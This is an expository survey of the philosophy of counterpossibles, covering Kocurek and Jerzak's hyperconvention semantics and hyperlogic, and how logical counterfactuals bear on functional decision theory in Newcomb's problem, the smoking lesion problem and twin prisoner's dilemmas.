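Kocurek and Jerzak's theory is compositional, so the semantic value of a complex sentence depends only on the values of its parts and how they are put together. The usual impossible-worlds theory is not compositional, because two sentences can be true at exactly the same worlds while their negations, which each impossible world assigns truth values separately, are true at different ones. With hyperconventions, if A and B are true at the same indices, then "not" operates on the same set in both cases under each hyperconvention, so their negations are also true at the same indices.

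In *Logic Talk*, Kocurek counts the failure of compositionality against impossible worlds, but not as a decisive objection. Compositionality gives the counterconventional account only a small advantage in the basic language. The equivalence proof shows that a hyperconvention can reproduce any list of sentences, so requiring compositionality rules out no combination of them. Compositionality matters more once the language can express generalizations about propositions.

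### Do any laws of counterfactuals survive?

Nolan and Cohen worry that if counterlogicals can be false, almost every law of counterfactual reasoning has a counterexample like the one about Priya and Quinn, where we suppose that conjunctions no longer entail their parts. Nolan even doubts that A □→ A always holds, because if nothing were true, then "Nothing is true" would not be true either.

Nolan makes an exception for modus ponens, the inference from A and A □→ B to B. A counterexample would need a true if-clause, and the if-clause of a counterlogical is never true.

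Kocurek, in *The Logic of Hyperlogic Part B*, doubts that the other laws can be saved by restricting them to possible if-clauses. Suppose Alice accepts a strange logic in which no conjunction entails its parts. She could have held different views and been right about logic, so "Alice is right about logic" is possible. But it seems that if Alice were right, no conjunction would entail its parts, so the laws would fail even with a possible if-clause. Someone could reply that if something possible happened, nothing impossible would, but Vander Laan's example of the program that prints "Contradiction!" casts doubt on that principle.

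Kocurek and Jerzak's appendix seems to confirm the worry. They prove that, without constraints on the selection function, the basic language has no distinctive laws of counterfactuals. If we start with any consistent sentence without □→ and substitute a different counterfactual for each atomic sentence, the result is also consistent. So "A □→ (B and C)" and "A □→ B" are logically independent, just as two different atomic sentences are.

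According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, revised 2025), Kocurek and Jerzak's account avoids Nolan's conclusion and leads to a non-trivial logic.

Both claims are correct, but they concern different languages. Suppose words have their Deviantsville meanings at the selected index, so that "and" means *or*, and only Quinn is sad there. Then "Priya is sad and Quinn is sad" is true at that index, but "Priya is sad" is not. The inference from the first sentence to the second fails in the basic language because "and" has changed meaning.

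Kocurek's richer language, hyperlogic, can also express a conjunction, written &, whose meaning is the same under every hyperconvention. "B & C" is true at an index exactly when B and C are both true there, though B and C themselves are still interpreted by the current hyperconvention. So "A □→ (B & C)" entails "A □→ B" for any selection function. The basic language cannot define & because it has no "according to" operator. Kocurek gives a complete set of axioms for counterfactuals in a version of hyperlogic that includes this operator.

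The readings therefore have different logics. If every word keeps its classical meaning and Success holds, all counterlogicals are true, so the counterexamples disappear. If every logical word can shift, the counterexamples remain. With &, only some of the words shift. Kocurek compares this to a student saying that "my professor" would have an easier class to teach if the student had never gone to college. The phrase refers to the person who is the student's professor in the actual world, but not in the imagined one. People may similarly keep the ordinary meaning of "and" in the then-clause while supposing that conjunctions do not entail their parts, which would explain why the inference about Priya still sounds tempting.

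Adding & preserves some laws by changing the sentences in them, so Nolan's point about the original sentences still stands. Defenders of impossible worlds can also add & to their language and stipulate that "B & C" is true at any world, possible or not, exactly when B and C are. Because the meaning of & is fixed, the inference to "B would be true" remains valid even if we suppose that "B & C" does not entail B. Kocurek is unsure whether this is a defect.

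### What hyperconventions cannot represent

A hyperconvention cannot assign a meaning to □→, because that meaning is an operation on sets of indices, and indices contain hyperconventions. The hyperconvention would have to be part of the operation it assigns. The theory therefore has trouble representing a different logic of counterfactuals. For instance, if Success holds, A □→ A is true at every index, and no hyperconvention can represent a logic where it is invalid.

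Kocurek proposes to avoid the circularity by using markers. A hyperconvention would assign a marker to □→, and the model would separately pair each marker with an operation on sets of indices. Changing the marker would change the meaning of □→, but no hyperconvention would have to contain the operation itself.

A single hyperconvention also cannot represent every logic. In the 2021 paper, a hyperconvention c represents a logic if the logic's valid inferences are exactly those that preserve truth at every world under c. The logic must therefore have certain properties. For example, adding premises must never make a valid inference invalid, and replacing part of a sentence with a logical equivalent must never affect whether an inference is valid.

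Under a hyperconvention, sentences true at the same worlds must have negations true at the same worlds. The Logic of Paradox violates this requirement. In that logic, "p or not p" and "q or not q" entail each other, because both are always true, though they may also be false. But their negations do not entail each other, since p might be both true and false while q is only true. So the 2021 definition excludes a leading logic for people who, like Param, think the Liar is both true and not true. A hyperconvention can still make a particular contradiction true without making everything true, as d does.

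Hyperlogic removes this limit by adding an entailment operator, ▷, which each hyperconvention interprets directly, so entailment no longer has to be preservation of truth. Kocurek proves that, given infinitely many worlds, any logic for the language without counterfactuals can be represented by a single hyperconvention, provided each inference has finitely many premises and one conclusion. The proof gives each sentence its own set of worlds and then defines ▷ to match the logic's list of valid inferences. This shows that the framework is flexible, but it does not explain why a logic's inferences are valid.

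The result still doesn't cover some logics, such as those whose premises have more structure than an ordered list, which Kocurek mentions in *The Logic of Hyperlogic Part A*. Names for logics are also rigid in hyperlogic, so what follows in intuitionistic logic cannot vary under a counterfactual supposition. To suppose non-trivially that intuitionistic logic validates the law of excluded middle, we would have to let the name "intuitionistic logic" refer to something else.

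### Talking about every proposition

Some claims about logic are about propositions in general. Kocurek, in *Hyperlogic*, contrasts these two:

- There is some contradiction whose truth would make everything true and not true.
- If there were a true contradiction, everything would be true and not true.

The claim that there is such a contradiction seems true, because one contradiction is the conjunction of "everything is both true and not true" and its negation. The other conditional seems false, since people who accept some contradictions need not accept them all. We need quantifiers over propositions, such as "for some p", to express the difference.

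Normally, "for some p" means that the rest of the sentence is true on some interpretation of p as a set of worlds. This causes trouble if impossible worlds are just lists of sentences. Changing which worlds make p true doesn't change which complex sentences are on the lists, so "p and not p" stays true at the same impossible worlds. As a result, if some contradiction would make q true, every contradiction would, which is plainly wrong if different contradictions can have different consequences.

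If the quantifier ranged over every way of rewriting the lists for sentences containing p, then for any impossible supposition, we could rewrite the lists so that "p and not p" is true at exactly the closest worlds. This would imply that some contradiction would be true if intuitionistic logic were correct, although intuitionists accept no contradictions.

Kocurek also considers giving each impossible world a rule that determines which complex sentences are true there, given an interpretation of the atomic ones. This avoids the original problem but loses inferences that ought to be valid. For example, "for some p, r would be true if p were" no longer entails "for some q, r would be true if q were", although the two differ only in the choice of variable. One could add a constraint to repair each failure, but Kocurek sees no independent reason for the constraints.

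Hyperconventions avoid these problems because their operations apply to sets of worlds, whatever sentence expresses them. The two-world model shows how one contradiction can hold without the others. Under d, if p is true only at w1, then "p and not p" is true at w1. If we reinterpret p as true only at w2, "not p" automatically becomes true only at w1, and "p and not p" is true nowhere.

However, the quantifiers cannot always range over every set of worlds. In a standard model of intuitionistic logic, the worlds are stages of inquiry, and "not A" is true at a stage if A is true neither then nor later. Suppose p were true at one stage but false from some later stage on. Then "not p" would be true at the later stage, so "not not p" would be false at the earlier one, even though p was true there. But intuitionists accept the inference from p to "not not p". Their models therefore require that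 whatever is true at a stage stays true. So in the full version of hyperlogic, each hyperconvention also specifies which sets of worlds count as propositions.

This is the strongest formal argument for hyperconventions, but it does not show that counterlogicals involve a change of meaning. Kocurek notes that one can use the system without accepting logical expressivism. One can even treat an index as an impossible world and its hyperconvention as part of what that world is like. The problems with quantifiers are a reason to give impossible worlds rules for the connectives. Whether those rules count as meanings depends on Quine's claim that anyone who denies a law of logic has changed the subject.

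## Use in functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that relies on counterpossibles. It holds that an agent should choose the output that would be best if its decision algorithm returned it. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard theories, and Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Critics object that FDT requires agents to suppose mathematical impossibilities but doesn't explain how to do so. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) replies to this objection, partly by using the counterconventional account.

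### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) favours the action that would be the best news. Taking only box B is good evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends this. Causal decision theory (CDT) favours the action that would have the best effects, and the agent can no longer affect what is in box B. If the million is there with probability p, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both.

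FDT looks at the agent's algorithm instead. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators working out the same sum, whose answers will match if neither makes a mistake. If the algorithm returned "one box", the predictor would probably have foreseen it. The expected values are:

- If the algorithm returned "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- If the algorithm returned "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

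FDT therefore recommends the same choice as EDT here, but not in the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but some people are born with a lesion that causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. EDT recommends against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. FDT, like CDT, recommends that people who enjoy smoking should smoke, since the lesion doesn't depend on what anyone's algorithm returns.

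Kocurek states the theory as a formula:

FDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) × V(a, s)

Here Δ is the decision situation, which consists of the agent's beliefs, options and values. The function δ represents the agent's algorithm by giving each option x a score, and "argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a" means that option a gets the highest score. V(a, s) is the value of choosing a when the world is in state s. P(s ‖ A) is the probability of s on the counterfactual supposition that A. For simplicity, Kocurek equates this with the probability that A □→ s. The agent multiplies V(a, s) by the probability of s for each state and adds up the results. The formula for CDT is the same, except that the agent supposes only that it chooses a.

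### Supposing that a function returns something else

A mathematical function could not have had different outputs. If δ gives "both boxes" the highest score in Newcomb's problem, there is no possible world where it gives "one box" the highest score, just as there is no possible world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. So one of the two suppositions in the calculation above is impossible. Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoning agents, call conditionals with such if-clauses logical counterfactuals.

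This makes vacuism a serious threat to FDT. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, worries that FDT's suppositions might work like those in proofs by contradiction, from which anything follows. In that case, if FDT recommended something it doesn't actually recommend, box B would be empty, contain a million, and contain a round square.

The formula would then be useless, because it would always value the option the function doesn't return above the one it does. Suppose an agent knows that its function returns "one box". If every counterpossible is true, box B would be both full and empty if the function returned "both boxes". Each state gets a probability of 1, so the formula adds $1,001,000 to $1,000 and values both boxes at $1,002,000, which is more than the $990,000 it assigns to one box. If the function actually returns "both boxes", the formula values one box at $1,000,000, which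 is more than the $11,000 it assigns to both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". Kocurek quotes a similar admission from Levinstein and Soares. In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares assume a graph that shows how a change in the algorithm's output would affect everything else. The graph has an arrow from the algorithm to the prediction, and the $990,000 follows from that arrow. But they know of no general method for finding the right graph, comparable to the existing methods for discovering causes.

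They consider this difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. I think this comparison helps only while the agent doesn't know what its function returns. Once it knows, it has to suppose something it knows to be impossible. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had already asked which laws of logic such a supposition would violate, and weren't sure that the question made sense.

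### Two readings of "the agent's algorithm"

Kocurek first replies that FDT rarely needs impossible suppositions. Like "my professor" in the example about the student who never went to college, "the agent's algorithm" has two readings inside a supposition. On the fixed reading, it refers to the function the agent actually uses, whose outputs could not have been different. On the variable reading, it refers at each world to whatever function the agent uses there. An agent who actually uses a two-boxing function could have used a one-boxing function, so the variable reading requires no impossible supposition.

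Kocurek argues that the variable reading is enough to produce FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. It also suits human beings better, because hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decision-making, and their calculations should reflect that uncertainty. Schwarz had made a similar point by asking why agents can't simply suppose that they are the kind of agent who chooses a given option.

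Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar variant of FDT, in which agents ask what would happen if they used a different decision function. They argue that the predictor would still be predicting the original function, so to keep her prediction accurate, the agent would have to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently. This argument seems wrong for Newcomb's problem. If the agent had used another function, a predictor who studies the agent would have studied that function, and nothing impossible would have to happen.

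Their objection is stronger when someone else runs the same function independently. In another of their examples, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to recommend cooperation, because the twins reason the same way. But on the variable reading, the agent can picture a world where it uses a different function and the twin still uses the old one. The twin's choice then stays the same, so defecting pays $1,000 more. Kocurek doesn't discuss this case. The variable reading could handle it if the supposition were about "the algorithm we share".

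In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong thinks it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what the world would be like if f(x) were b when it is really a. Leong proposes finding a similar function that does return b and substituting it for f in every process that depends on f. In the prisoner's dilemma, this changes both players at once, so the proposal would cover the twin. Leong doesn't specify how similar the new function has to be, or in what ways.

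Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, develops a related idea using standard causal models. The agent's decision theory is an ordinary variable that may influence the prediction, and a policy-maker wants to know which theory people should follow. CDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. CDT does better only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is a tenth of a percentage point.

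Nothing in this analysis is impossible, but it addresses which theory the policy-maker should promote, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem wants to know which boxes to take.

### Agents that know their own code

The impossible suppositions return under an assumption that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. It holds when an agent is certain that it would still use the function it actually uses, whatever that function recommended. If δ̂ stands for the agent's algorithm on the variable reading and δ for the same algorithm on the fixed reading, the assumption is:

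P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

The two readings then give the same results under some modest further assumptions, so the variable reading no longer avoids the problem. Kocurek thinks people seldom satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, though a decision theorist might if they were so convinced by a theory that they were certain they would follow it whatever it recommended. The assumption may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and Kocurek notes that FDT was originally meant to guide artificial agents.

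A program that knows its own code can still suppose that its programmers had written something else, just as someone who knows that it snowed can suppose that it hadn't. Counterfactual Robustness therefore requires the agent both to know its code and to hold it fixed inside the supposition. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason for assuming that the agent will hold it fixed.

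Kocurek notes that the assumption also conflicts with the principle that every possible world is closer than every impossible one. The agent has to ignore possible worlds where it runs different code in favour of impossible worlds where the same code returns something else. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor prefers to let the source code vary with the policy under consideration, because this doesn't lead to logical incoherence.

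The twin case may be the best reason to hold the code fixed, because a supposition about the function itself automatically applies to everyone who runs that function.

### Keeping the probabilities coherent

Schwarz also doubts that an agent who supposes something impossible still has coherent probabilities. The agent is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but these can entail that the function does not return what the agent supposes it returns. In probability theory, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so the agent would have to be certain of both the supposition and its negation.

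Kocurek illustrates the problem with the supposition "A and not A". If this has a probability of 1, then A and "not A" must each have a probability of 1, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. But the probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A, so it must also be 0.

Kocurek replies that this argument confuses two meanings of "not". One belongs to the agent, who may use the word in a non-classical way under the supposition. The other belongs to the theorist, who states the axioms of probability and always uses the word classically. Let ¬ and ∧ be the agent's "not" and "and", and let − and ∩ be the theorist's. If P* gives the agent's probabilities after supposing A ∧ ¬A, then:

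- P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1
- P*(A ∩ −A) = 0

P* does not violate the axioms, because they apply to the theorist's words. For example, in the two-world model from the formal semantics, "It is raining" is true at w1 under the hyperconvention d, and so is its negation in the agent's sense. If the agent puts all its probability on this index, both sentences have probability 1. The theorist's negation is true only at indices where "It is raining" is not true, so it has probability 0.

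This answers the objection well, but it doesn't favour shifting meanings over impossible worlds, because defenders of impossible worlds can add a fixed "not" to their language just as they can add &.

The answer also does not address another of Schwarz's objections. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory fits a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on rational preferences and beliefs. Schwarz replies that the theorem applies only if an option is true on the supposition used to evaluate it. But FDT tells agents to refuse to pay blackmailers because, if the algorithm recommended refusing, there would probably be no blackmail and therefore nothing to refuse.

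### Which world goes with the new meaning?

Kocurek thinks shifting meanings can also help explain how agents know what would follow from an impossible supposition. The agents look for pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the if-clause true, and check whether the then-clause is true for those pairs too. Kocurek doesn't apply this method to Newcomb's problem, where the answer would depend on which pairs we choose.

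Suppose the agent knows that its function, which it calls F, returns "both boxes". The predictor is 99% reliable, so there is a 1% chance that box B is full. The agent then supposes that F returned "one box". On a purely counterconventional reading, the world stays the same and "F" refers to a different function that returns "one box". Changing what "F" refers to doesn't change the contents of box B, so the chance that it is full is still 1%. The expected value is $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both, as CDT recommends.

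To get FDT's answer, the world has to change along with the meaning:

| What changes when F returns "one box" | Chance that box B is full | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the meaning of "F" | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| The meaning of "F" and the world | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The counterconventional account allows the meanings of words and the facts about the world to change together, as in the conditional about Pluto and the overwhelmed astronomers. The obvious world to choose is one where the agent runs a one-boxing function, the predictor has foreseen this, and we use "F" to name that function. But the variable reading would pick the same world. The new meaning of "F" lets the agent say that it would still run F, but the change in the world makes one box the better choice.

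The twin raises the same difficulty. The account allows a reading on which "My twin runs F" has to stay true under the new meaning, so the twin also runs the new function and the agent should cooperate. It also allows a reading on which the twin keeps the old function, and then the agent should defect.

Schwarz also asks which of the function's outputs in other decision problems change when we suppose that it returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem. Many functions return "one box" there but differ elsewhere. If the supposition changes those other outputs too, FDT might recommend an action because of the advantages of a different action in a different problem. The counterconventional account doesn't settle which outputs stay the same.

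Kocurek concedes that the proposal is "not a complete theory of counterpossibles". Agents consider only a few reasonable interpretations, and which ones are reasonable depends on context, so in a sense the problem remains. Kocurek doubts that any single measure of closeness works in every case, and suggests that artificial agents could learn which measures yield them the most utility.

Agents trained in this way might well learn to use the second row of the table, since a predictor who studies them would then give them more money. But many defenders of CDT think Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrational behaviour, so they wouldn't accept these earnings as evidence that one-boxing is rational. Kocurek also favours CDT, and accepts FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument.

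### Logical counterfactuals in agent foundations

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* starts by comparing counterfactuals to probabilities. The axioms of probability don't tell people what to believe, but they rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs. Demski thinks counterfactuals may likewise be subjective, apart from a few constraints. One proposed constraint is that an agent's counterfactual expectations about an action should match its expectations conditional on taking that action. Demski argues that if they differ, someone can offer the agent bets that are sure to lose it money.

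Kocurek's proposal lacks this kind of rule. Demski's constraint would favour the second row of the table, because box B is 99% likely to be full given that the agent takes one box. But it would also make agents follow EDT, which Demski doesn't entirely want. In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, EDT agents can prove that crossing a bridge would turn out badly, so they never cross, although it seems they could cross safely. Demski wants the two kinds of expectation to match in real situations but not always in hypothetical ones, and has not yet worked out a theory that achieves this.

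Some recent work avoids logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes them as "not yet mathematically well-defined". Its agents have beliefs about their own policies and treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

*Operationalizing FDT*, a recent post on the Alignment Forum, tries to define logical counterfactuals. It proposes a graph showing which logical facts depend on which others, based on patterns of statistical independence. The agent forgets whatever depends on its algorithm's output before supposing that the algorithm returns a different output.

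The forgetting matters in a problem where a driver rescues someone from the desert only if she predicts that they will pay her once they reach town. An agent already in town has to forget that it is there, because otherwise paying seems pointless. The post leaves part of the procedure to intuition and acknowledges that a proper formalization would not.

Another recent post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, replaces counterpossibles with a search for processes that compute the same thing as the agent's decision process. The agent can look for them by ordinary means, such as comparing code or testing many inputs. If the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, the agent assumes its choice also fixes the simulation's choice, and takes one box. If it finds no process it can use to its advantage, it follows CDT.

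Such an agent still has to evaluate choices it will not make, and each evaluation starts from a false assumption. The post's solution is to limit the agent's reasoning so that it never reaches a contradiction.
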